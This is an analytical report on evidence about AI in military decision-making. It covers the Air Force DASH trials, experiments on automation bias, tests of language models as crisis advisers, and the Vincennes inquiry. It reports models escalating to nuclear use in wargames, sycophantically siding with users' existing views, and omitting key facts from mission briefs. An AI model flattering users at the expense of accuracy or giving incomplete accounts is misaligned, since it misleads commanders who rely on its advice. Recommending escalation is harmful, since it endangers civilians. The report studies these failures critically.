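In the DASH 3 results, the 97% figure is for "the best in machine-class solutions", while the 48% figure is for typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said the results showed that AI could improve both speed and accuracy, but the best crew may have done much better than 48% and the average tool worse than 97%.

The best score among seven tools is also likely to be partly luck. Suppose all seven were equally good, each producing workable plans 80% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each. By chance alone, the top scorer would typically reach about 90%. The 97% score could still mostly reflect skill, but finding out would require testing the same tool again on new problems.

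The crews' 48% success rate is also odd. If trained operators' plans really fail more than half the time, the armed forces have a serious problem even without AI. The scoring may have been strict, or the crews may have been unused to the task. The release omits who judged the plans, what standard they used, and whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools more, but she described some of their output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. Her account suggests that the tools were useful but that some of their output still needed finishing. Her growing trust is not evidence that they were reliable, although they may have been.

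#### Hallucinations and conditions

Ohlund's team did not observe any hallucinations, cases in which an AI model makes something up. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. The two findings are compatible, because a plan can fail without containing anything invented. For example, it might schedule a real aircraft to meet a real tanker ten minutes after the aircraft runs out of fuel. A tired officer could also miss an error like that more easily than an invented squadron.

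DASH 3 was easier than a war in other ways. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Neither release mentions an enemy who jammed communications or fed the software false data. Because DASH 2 began with a target that someone had already identified, it could not test for mistakes made in combining data. If that target had been a lorry mistaken for another vehicle, a tool could still have got full marks for choosing a weapon suited to the reported vehicle.

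### Why a successful trial can miss rare errors

The mistakes that matter most in targeting are probably too rare for trials of this size to measure. If a tool handles n separate problems without a single failure, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is about 3 ÷ n. (Statisticians call this the rule of three. It uses the usual 95% confidence level and works best when n is large.)

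DASH 2 had about 20 problems. Even if a tool had solved all of them, its true failure rate could have been as high as 14%. Generating 300 solutions per problem adds little evidence of reliability, since one error in how the tool represents a problem may make all 300 wrong.

The Pentagon said that staff had misidentified one target in about 900 during the Kosovo campaign. To show with 95% confidence that new software does no worse, a trial would need about 2,700 targets in a row without a misidentification. No live exercise is likely to include that many, but the military could replay old drone video and satellite images for which it now knows the right answers. It could add decoys, snow and outdated records to see which of them cause the software or its users to make mistakes.

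The services could also pool the results of their separate trials, which they don't seem to do well at present. In an April 2025 report cited by CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned" in the Pentagon's work on CJADC2.

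## Experiments on how people use machine advice

The published results of trials such as DASH include scores for the software's plans but little about what crews did with the bad ones. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people respond to bad advice from machines, mostly by planting mistakes in the advice of an otherwise helpful machine. The results vary widely. People followed 65% of the wrong instructions in one experiment and about 8% in another. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the tasks and the participants.

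### Missing a problem and following bad advice

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as an analyst might by never opening an image in which the software found nothing. An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong instruction although other information contradicts it, as when an analyst confirms that a lorry is a launcher because the software had labelled it one.

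*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight short simulated flights with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions at another six. The researchers warned the students that the aid could fail but said the map and gauges never did.

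Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and almost a quarter followed all six, although the gauge or map that contradicted each one was on the same screen.

The students guessed that the aid was right a little over 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain this. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. Students who thought the aid failed more often seem to have made fewer errors. Skitka reports the reverse, that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and treats it as something of a puzzle, but the question asked how often the aid had failed, not how often it was right.

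Even with these mistakes, students with the aid gave more correct responses than those without it, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having unless the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented. In targeting, they could easily be that much more harmful if the software mostly prevents operators from missing launchers but sometimes causes a strike on a family's car.

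Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight data on computer screens, fly scenarios in which they could make either kind of error. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not appeared. An officer who sincerely recalls checking a target may be making the same mistake.

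### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Skitka's students had to do several tasks at once, so some of their errors may have come from overload. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a simpler task with a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

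Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still going through it.

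The main finding was that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after the algorithm's advice. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. The study measured background with an index that combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better at judging when to use it.

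Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the top of that curve is based on few people. The curve also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have contradicted about half of all first answers. If hardly anyone switched when the algorithm agreed with them, a rate of 25% means that people switched in roughly half the cases where it disagreed.

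Switching answers on the system's advice may also have been sensible. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone doing little better than chance has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Participants could not check how accurate the system really was, so their willingness to switch is weak evidence of automation bias.

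### The West Point study

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to future army officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course at the United States Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

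The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the algorithm's advice.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

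The two sets of percentages for wrong advice measure the same behaviour with different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the analysed trials, including those in which the algorithm was right. If the algorithm was wrong in half of the trials, the cadets received wrong advice about 258 times and followed it 20 times, which is 7.8%. The same calculation for the public gives 18.0%. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% come from a regression restricted to wrong-advice trials, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. These estimates are the better guide to how often people follow software when it is wrong.

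Cadets made this error less than half as often as the public on either measure. The estimate for cadets is imprecise because it is based on only about 20 errors, and its 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1%.

#### Did both groups reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues probably overstate how often people rejected correct advice. They treat the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. A rate that high would be a serious problem, because ignoring a correct machine can also kill people, as happened when the crew of the Vincennes did so.

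With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and algorithmic advice in 44% of rounds, there should have been about 520 trials, very close to the 516 analysed. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the algorithm's advice matched the cadet's first answer. Since the study defined following advice as switching to match it, a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, received matching advice from the algorithm and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

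The practice rounds, of which cadets got 77% right, allow a rough correction. If cadets did as well in the easy rounds, they had already given the right answer in about 199 of their 258 correct-advice trials and had nothing to change. That leaves about 30 real rejections, or 6% of all trials. The public got only 52% right in practice, and the same method leaves about 300 rejections, or 19%. These figures are shaky because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the two groups may have differed a good deal. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

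The same definition can also hide an error that the cadet and the algorithm share. A cadet who mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and then received the same wrong answer from the algorithm, would count as having correctly rejected wrong advice. In a headquarters, this case could be the most dangerous, because nobody sees a reason to check again when the analyst and the software agree.

#### How far the result reaches

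Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better record, but their design cannot show this. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had had a chance to see chatbots make things up. The researchers reply that identifying an aircraft does not require knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is sound, but attitudes may have changed more than understanding. Among the cadets, the share who disagreed that AI is more accurate than people was 7 percentage points larger than the share who agreed, while in the public sample the share who agreed was 27 points larger.

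The cadets are also not serving officers. Experience might make officers more careful, but it would not necessarily do so. Wrong suggestions from software have made radiologists at every level of experience worse at reading mammograms.

The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answer. It also did not reproduce the conditions in which people might stop checking. The survey took a median of 12 minutes and covered ten aircraft. Participants did not have to work through hundreds of targets at night with a commander waiting, and they had no orders to keep up with the software. Kahn and colleagues note that instructions to trust an algorithm more than is warranted could cause the same mistakes even if no individual was biased.

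### Targeting decisions and officers' trust

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting. It reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a system that recommends targets. Shereshevsky, one of the three researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

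This finding is good evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But comparing approval rates cannot show whether people rely on the software too much, because someone can approve fewer strikes on a machine's advice than on an officer's and still approve too many in both cases. And preferring the officer's advice is a mistake only if the software is at least as accurate.

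Participants may also have been more careful than they would be at work. A reader made this point in a comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the study, citing reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets in as little as 20 seconds.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked more senior people about their attitudes. In October 2023, he showed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges descriptions of an imaginary AI technology in a large war. In this conjoint experiment, each description combined nine randomly chosen features, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed. Comparing the ratings of many combinations shows how much each feature matters on average.

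On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 at the highest number of civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia also used the technology made no clear difference to trust.

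These officers did not trust AI unconditionally. But the descriptions told them how precise the technology was and how many civilians had died, which an officer approving a strike does not know in advance. They also never had to accept or refuse a recommendation. Skitka's students distrusted their aid more than was warranted and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so distrust on a questionnaire is weak evidence of how an officer will respond when a system recommends a target.

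Another possibility is that people hardly use the software's advice. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, sometimes with "vision AI" that labelled objects on the screen and sometimes without. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre draws on these experiments to question whether such tools affect people's choices much in either direction. Tools with so little effect would cause few errors but also prevent few.

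### Why a more accurate system can get less checking

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Users have a reason to keep watching a machine that sometimes performs badly, which may be why some soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed when bad weather made an algorithm perform worse.

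People also learn from their checks, and each one that finds no mistake leads them to expect that the next will be a waste of time. Suppose each check takes five minutes and the software is wrong once in 100 recommendations. An analyst then spends more than eight hours on average to find one mistake, and can easily finish a shift without finding any. If the software improves to one mistake in 1,000, finding one takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks.

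It is sometimes right to check a better machine less. Eight hours of work to catch one mistake may not be worthwhile when the software sorts supply requests, but it is well worthwhile when the mistake would mean bombing the wrong house. However, analysts notice the work that every check takes, while they may never learn about the mistakes that got through.

Less checking can cancel out much of the gain from better software. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its users check carefully enough to catch 80% of the errors, two wrong recommendations in every 100 get through. A new version might be wrong in only 2% of cases, but if its users check less carefully and catch only 20% of the errors, 1.6 in every 100 still get through. If the new version also lets the headquarters handle 500 targets a day instead of 100, the number of wrong targets approved rises from two a day to eight.

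The aircraft experiments could not detect this effect because the advice was right only about half the time and participants saw too little of it to form a habit. Measuring the effect would require an experiment in which people work for days with software that is nearly always right, except for a few planted errors.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

#### Training, reminders and a second person

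Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies on the same flight task. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. One group was told it could check the aid's instructions, and another was told it had to. A third group also had to check them, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids and how both kinds of error happen. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

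Only explaining the bias made a measurable difference. Students who received the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could check. That is about a third fewer, but still 43% of the wrong instructions, and the explanation did not reduce errors of omission. Students ordered to check followed an average of 3.31, but the difference between this and 3.84 could have been due to chance.

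Adding a second person did not help either, which counts against rules that rely on two people approving each target. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's duties. A reviewer with no other work might catch more errors, but staff in a busy headquarters usually have other duties too.

In Mosier's study, telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

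#### Explanations

In the second Israeli experiment, more detailed information made participants equally willing to act on the software's advice and a human officer's. According to another reader's comment on Schneier's post, the scenarios showed three pieces of source data. *Black Box Warfare* concludes that providing such information reduces aversion to machine advice and leads people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

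An explanation that makes people readier to accept a recommendation is useful when the recommendation is correct. But if the software has mistaken a lorry for a launcher, three plausible reasons could make the mistake easier to approve, especially if all three come from the same image. A fair test would therefore include wrong recommendations and measure whether explanations help people to reject them. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI.

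#### Displayed confidence

Participants in the aircraft studies were told how much testing the adviser had undergone, a crude form of displayed confidence. In the nine-country survey, describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised how often people changed their answers by less than 2 percentage points. The cadets responded more strongly, switching in 8.5% of cases when the adviser, human or algorithm, was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not.

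Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested system is reasonable, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, because the researchers had set the advice at random. The cadets were responding to a claim they could not check. Officers given a vendor's accuracy figure would be in a similar position, and an inflated figure could do real harm. Neither study tested a score that changes from one target to the next, such as "launcher 55%", so the studies cannot show whether such a score would make people look harder at doubtful cases.

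#### Judging before seeing the advice

Romeo and Conti concluded that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. One way is to have them record their own judgment before seeing the advice. Everyone in the aircraft studies identified the aircraft before receiving any advice, which may help explain why cadets followed wrong advice in about 8% of cases, while Skitka's students did so in 65%. The comparison is weak, though, because the students were also steering and watching gauges, and neither experiment compared people who judged first with people who saw the advice first.

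Imagery analysts often work in the opposite order. According to Rear Admiral Baker, analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency begin by running computer vision over an image, so they may see the software's label before forming a view. The agency could have analysts examine a random one in 20 images before seeing the labels. This would take some of the time the software saves, but it would show how often analysts reach a different answer when they have not seen the software's.

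## Tests of language models as military advisers

Advice on how to respond to a naval blockade can't be checked against a known right answer, as an image label can. Researchers therefore mostly test large language models as military advisers by giving them a written crisis. They describe the situation in a prompt, assign the model a role such as head of state or adviser, and ask it what to do.

In some tests the model picks from a list of actions, so researchers can rank the actions by severity and count how often it picks violent ones. In others it answers in free text, which is closer to what a military staff would read but harder to score. Researchers can also repeat a question to see whether the answer changes, or ask human experts the same question and compare their answers with the model's.

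The best-known tests are about whether to go to war, often with nuclear weapons. Only a few recent tests resemble a staff's ordinary work of reading reports and drafting plans.

### The crisis simulations of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which one model played eight invented countries at once. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict, and lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. Another model then summarised the consequences.

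Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. All five escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. The countries the models controlled tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers caution that the results depend on how they wrote the prompts and are not strong evidence of how such models would act in general.

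The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts by putting both through a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

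### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes games he ran between newer models. Two nuclear-armed states choose their moves at the same time from 30 options, which range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side announces a move but may make a different one. The simulation occasionally replaces a chosen move with a more violent one to represent an accident. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games lasting 329 turns in all.

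In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Claude used them for 86% of the sides it played, Gemini for 79% and GPT-5.2 for 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated its lesser strikes or threats. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

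Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold for one of the six sides it played in games without a deadline, and for all eight sides it played in games with a deadline. Payne suggests that safety training made the model restrained by default, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override that restraint. He acknowledges that he cannot prove this, and that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain some of the change.

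The scripts also encouraged the models to use force. One included a warning to the attacking side that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude gave that as a reason for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. This makes the games a poor measure of how aggressive a model is without such pressure. The effect of the deadline still matters, because questions in a headquarters often have deadlines.

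Jensen's team, from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has tested language models for the Pentagon, used single decisions instead of games. Its members wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those, the model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The team changed the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then put each one five times to eight models:

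- Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick, from American companies
- DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B, from Chinese ones

The share of escalation answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers and none of Claude's.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, as did a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which used a board game where one side has nuclear weapons and the other cannot retaliate. GPT-5.2's results differed so much across the three studies that they look as if they came from different models.

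| Test | What the model decided | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Every move in a game of up to 40 turns | 64% of the sides it played |
| Touchent | The last move of a game in which launching always wins | 93% to 100% of runs |

Part of the gap comes from counting games rather than turns. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games that long. The rest of the gap must come mainly from differences in the situations and instructions. A figure such as "95% of games" is therefore a poor guide to what the same model would advise in a different crisis.

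### The same facts, different advice

Language models can give different answers to the same question, which a staff officer who asks only once would not see. Jensen and colleagues found that a model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

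Models' free-text answers show similar differences. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) to advise the American president during a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The researchers collected 20 answers at a time and used software to score how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms typically scored 0.08, and changing the meaning scored 0.37.

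Each of the five models gave answers that differed from one another by more than rewording could explain. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, both recommended going to the United Nations. But one advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops, while the other advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannon.

Part of this variation is deliberate, because companies normally run their models with some randomness. Shrivastava and colleagues turned the randomness off for the four OpenAI models and reworded the briefing in 20 ways without changing its meaning. The answers varied less, but still more than they would have if the advice had stayed the same.

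An instruction that adds no facts can have an even larger effect. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when it was already winning and had no need to. That rose to 93% when it was told to do all its reasoning in English, the language of the prompt, and was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. When Touchent left out the instruction and translated the whole prompt into Japanese, Sonnet never launched. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese but rose to 100% in French and Portuguese. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

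Some variation in the models' advice is reasonable. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, but the two countries have different forces and doctrines. Two good officers can also disagree about the same crisis. Neither Jensen nor Shrivastava measured how much human experts' answers vary, so the models may be no less consistent than a group of colonels. However, a commander who consults several colonels hears them disagree, while a single answer from a model doesn't show how much its answers vary.

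Software could show how much a model's answers vary by asking it the same question five times and displaying all the answers. An officer could take a wide spread as a sign that the recommendation was unreliable. Agreement would be weaker evidence that it was sound, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

### Agreement with the commander

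Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *PARROT* (2025), a general test of sycophancy, reviews research that attributes it partly to training. Companies train models to give answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs.

All the models tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave users more reasons for their existing view than against it. The study found no significant trend since 2024, so newer models do not seem to have fixed this. It also found that even chatbots set up to be more sycophantic than usual did not polarise people's choices. Sycophantic advice may therefore do less harm than expected, at least in everyday decisions.

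Those studies concern general advice, and tests of sycophancy in military planning are hard to find. Researchers could easily design one by giving a model two copies of the same intelligence file, one with a note that the commander favours attacking at dawn, and counting how often the recommendation changed. They would also have to distinguish planning for the commander's goal, which a staff should do, from misstating facts to suit his plan, such as describing a bridge as intact because the plan requires it.

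### Reading a file and drafting a brief

The test closest to staff work is *MA-Bench*, by Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), who mostly work at Scale AI. It covers mission analysis, in which a staff reads its orders and intelligence and defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a brief identifies a particular risk or treats an unconfirmed report as fact.

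Twenty models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right, ahead of Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5. (Meta has owned a large stake in Scale AI since 2025, but the margins at the top are too small to separate neighbouring models anyway.) Across the sixteen main models, the pass rate for points the brief should contain depended on how much reasoning they needed:

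| Where the answer was | Points the models included |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Spread over several documents | 49% |
| Not stated, so the model had to infer it | 33% |

At least 60% of the missed points were omissions. In one crisis, the file named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only of "willing regional partners". The sentence is true and reads well, but a planner who needs an airfield has to know which government to ask. An officer would notice such an omission only by reading the original file, which the brief was supposed to make unnecessary.

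#### Invented and overstated facts

Only 1.6% of the missed points involved wrong or unsupported content, but this figure doesn't measure how often the briefs contained invented facts. The grader, another language model, had the brief and the list of items but not the documents. If a brief included a made-up enemy battalion that no item mentioned, the grader could not detect the error.

The test was better at detecting overstatement. The briefs contained about four of the listed mistakes each. They were worst in the section on known facts, where the mistake being checked for appeared 44% of the time. One such mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as fact, so a brief, like the map, can omit the warning that a report is unconfirmed.

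There is little other evidence on whether language models invent facts in this work. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot did well at summarising a handbook and a mission report, but the researchers judged this informally and did not count errors. The Air Force team behind the DASH 3 trial reported no invented facts in its tools' plans. A proper test would trace every statement in a summary to a sentence in the source.

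#### What a score of 62% means

The score is hard to interpret because no human staff wrote briefs for comparison. The best model would be nearly as good as experienced planners if they scored 65%, but far behind if they scored 95%. Four planners graded a sample of the model briefs and agreed only moderately on what counted as a pass. When a majority of them agreed on a verdict, the software grader matched it 78% of the time.

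Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that a human team needs a week or more to produce such a brief. A model's draft, written far sooner, could be very useful, but it could be risky if staff stop reading the documents themselves.

### Whether the plans would work

Even with a good brief, a plan needs enough fuel, a passable road and a lawful target to be workable. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that COA-GPT's developers judged the plans from this earlier tool for generating courses of action by the results of simulated battles, not by military doctrine. Those results show whether a plan beats the simulated opponent, but if the simulator leaves out fuel, they can't show whether the tanks would run out.

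*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from military history. The models' tactical reasoning broke down in complex terrain and when one side was much stronger. The large commercial models mostly kept to the laws of war, but small models designed to run on field equipment broke them in up to about 70% of cases. Compressing a model to fit on a smaller computer also made it perform much worse. A unit that loses its connection to a data centre and switches to a small local model could therefore get much worse advice even though the screen looks similar.

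The Air Force's DASH trials remain the best public evidence on whether AI can produce workable plans, though their scoring is unclear. Academic work has not supplied clearer evidence. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied how to fit AI into the planning procedures that staffs follow.

### Objections to the tests

Many of these tests put the model in charge, while a system like MSS leaves the decision to a person. An officer can reject a suggestion to use nuclear weapons, and most of a staff's questions are about fuel, roads and enemy positions. A model that launches missiles in a board game may still summarise supply reports well. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another.

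This is a good reason not to treat the nuclear results as forecasts of what MSS would recommend. It offers less reassurance about inconsistency and omissions, which can affect a supply report as easily as a war plan. The experiments on people also show that human reviewers accept some wrong advice.

Multiple-choice questions can also distort the answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others. On arms control, every model that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation. But the scenario writers thought most of the models' alternatives resembled one of the original options, so the list probably simplified the advice more than it reversed it.

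New models also come out faster than researchers can publish tests of them. Payne's study of GPT-5.2 appeared in February 2026, and by October *MA-Bench* was testing GPT-6 Astra. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for new models, published tests will usually describe an older model than the one officers are using.

The military may also use adapted versions of language models. *SALUTE* (2026), for example, tests models on defence questions and adapts them for defence work. Adaptation can change a model's basic behaviour. In *MA-Bench*, the content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off nine briefs in mid-sentence, and a version without that filter would presumably have finished them. It is unknown whether that version would also give more aggressive advice.

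None of these studies tested a model as installed in MSS or any other classified system, where its instructions, documents and tools would differ. Jensen and colleagues say that each configuration needs its own independent evaluation. The armed forces may have done this in secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether the installed models are more or less steady than the public ones.

### What has held up as models changed

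The most durable finding is that the models are inconsistent. Tests found this in GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and in all eight models that Jensen's team tested in 2026. Models have also repeatedly been sensitive to how a question is put, from the 2024 wargames to Payne's deadlines, but this varies between models. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices in three of Jensen's eight models. In Touchent's game, five of the nine models launched in most runs, whatever the language.

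Model rankings have not been consistent across tests. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons more often than its rivals in Payne's games, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never used nuclear weapons in Jensen's scenarios. A buyer cannot tell from the published results whether the different model or the different test explains the change. Country of origin does not predict a model's rate of nuclear choices either, since the models with the highest and lowest rates in Jensen's test were both Chinese.

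The claim that models are more aggressive than human experts has not been retested in a comparable way. The main evidence for it is Lamparth's 2024 wargame, because neither Payne's games nor Jensen's scenarios included human players.

The evidence on omissions covers a shorter period because *MA-Bench* is new, but all the models it tested did worse on points they had to infer than on points the documents stated. Newer models may leave out less, since GPT-6 Astra scored clearly higher than the older GPT-5.4. Giving a model more time to reason made no consistent difference.

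## What earlier accident inquiries found

Accident inquiries examine real decisions, which investigators reconstruct from recordings, documents and testimony. Tests of language models, by contrast, use invented crises, and most experiments on people use students or survey respondents. Three of the best documented inquiries concern an airliner shot down by an American cruiser in 1988, the American bombing of an embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and two friendly aircraft shot down by Patriot missile batteries in 2003. None of the systems involved used modern AI, but in each case people had to decide how far to rely on a machine or a database.

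### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects radar, displays and missiles. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, in places second by second.

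The Airbus airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment around the control room. The airliner was heading almost straight for the ship and did not answer radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers had known about it for roughly four minutes when he decided to fire.

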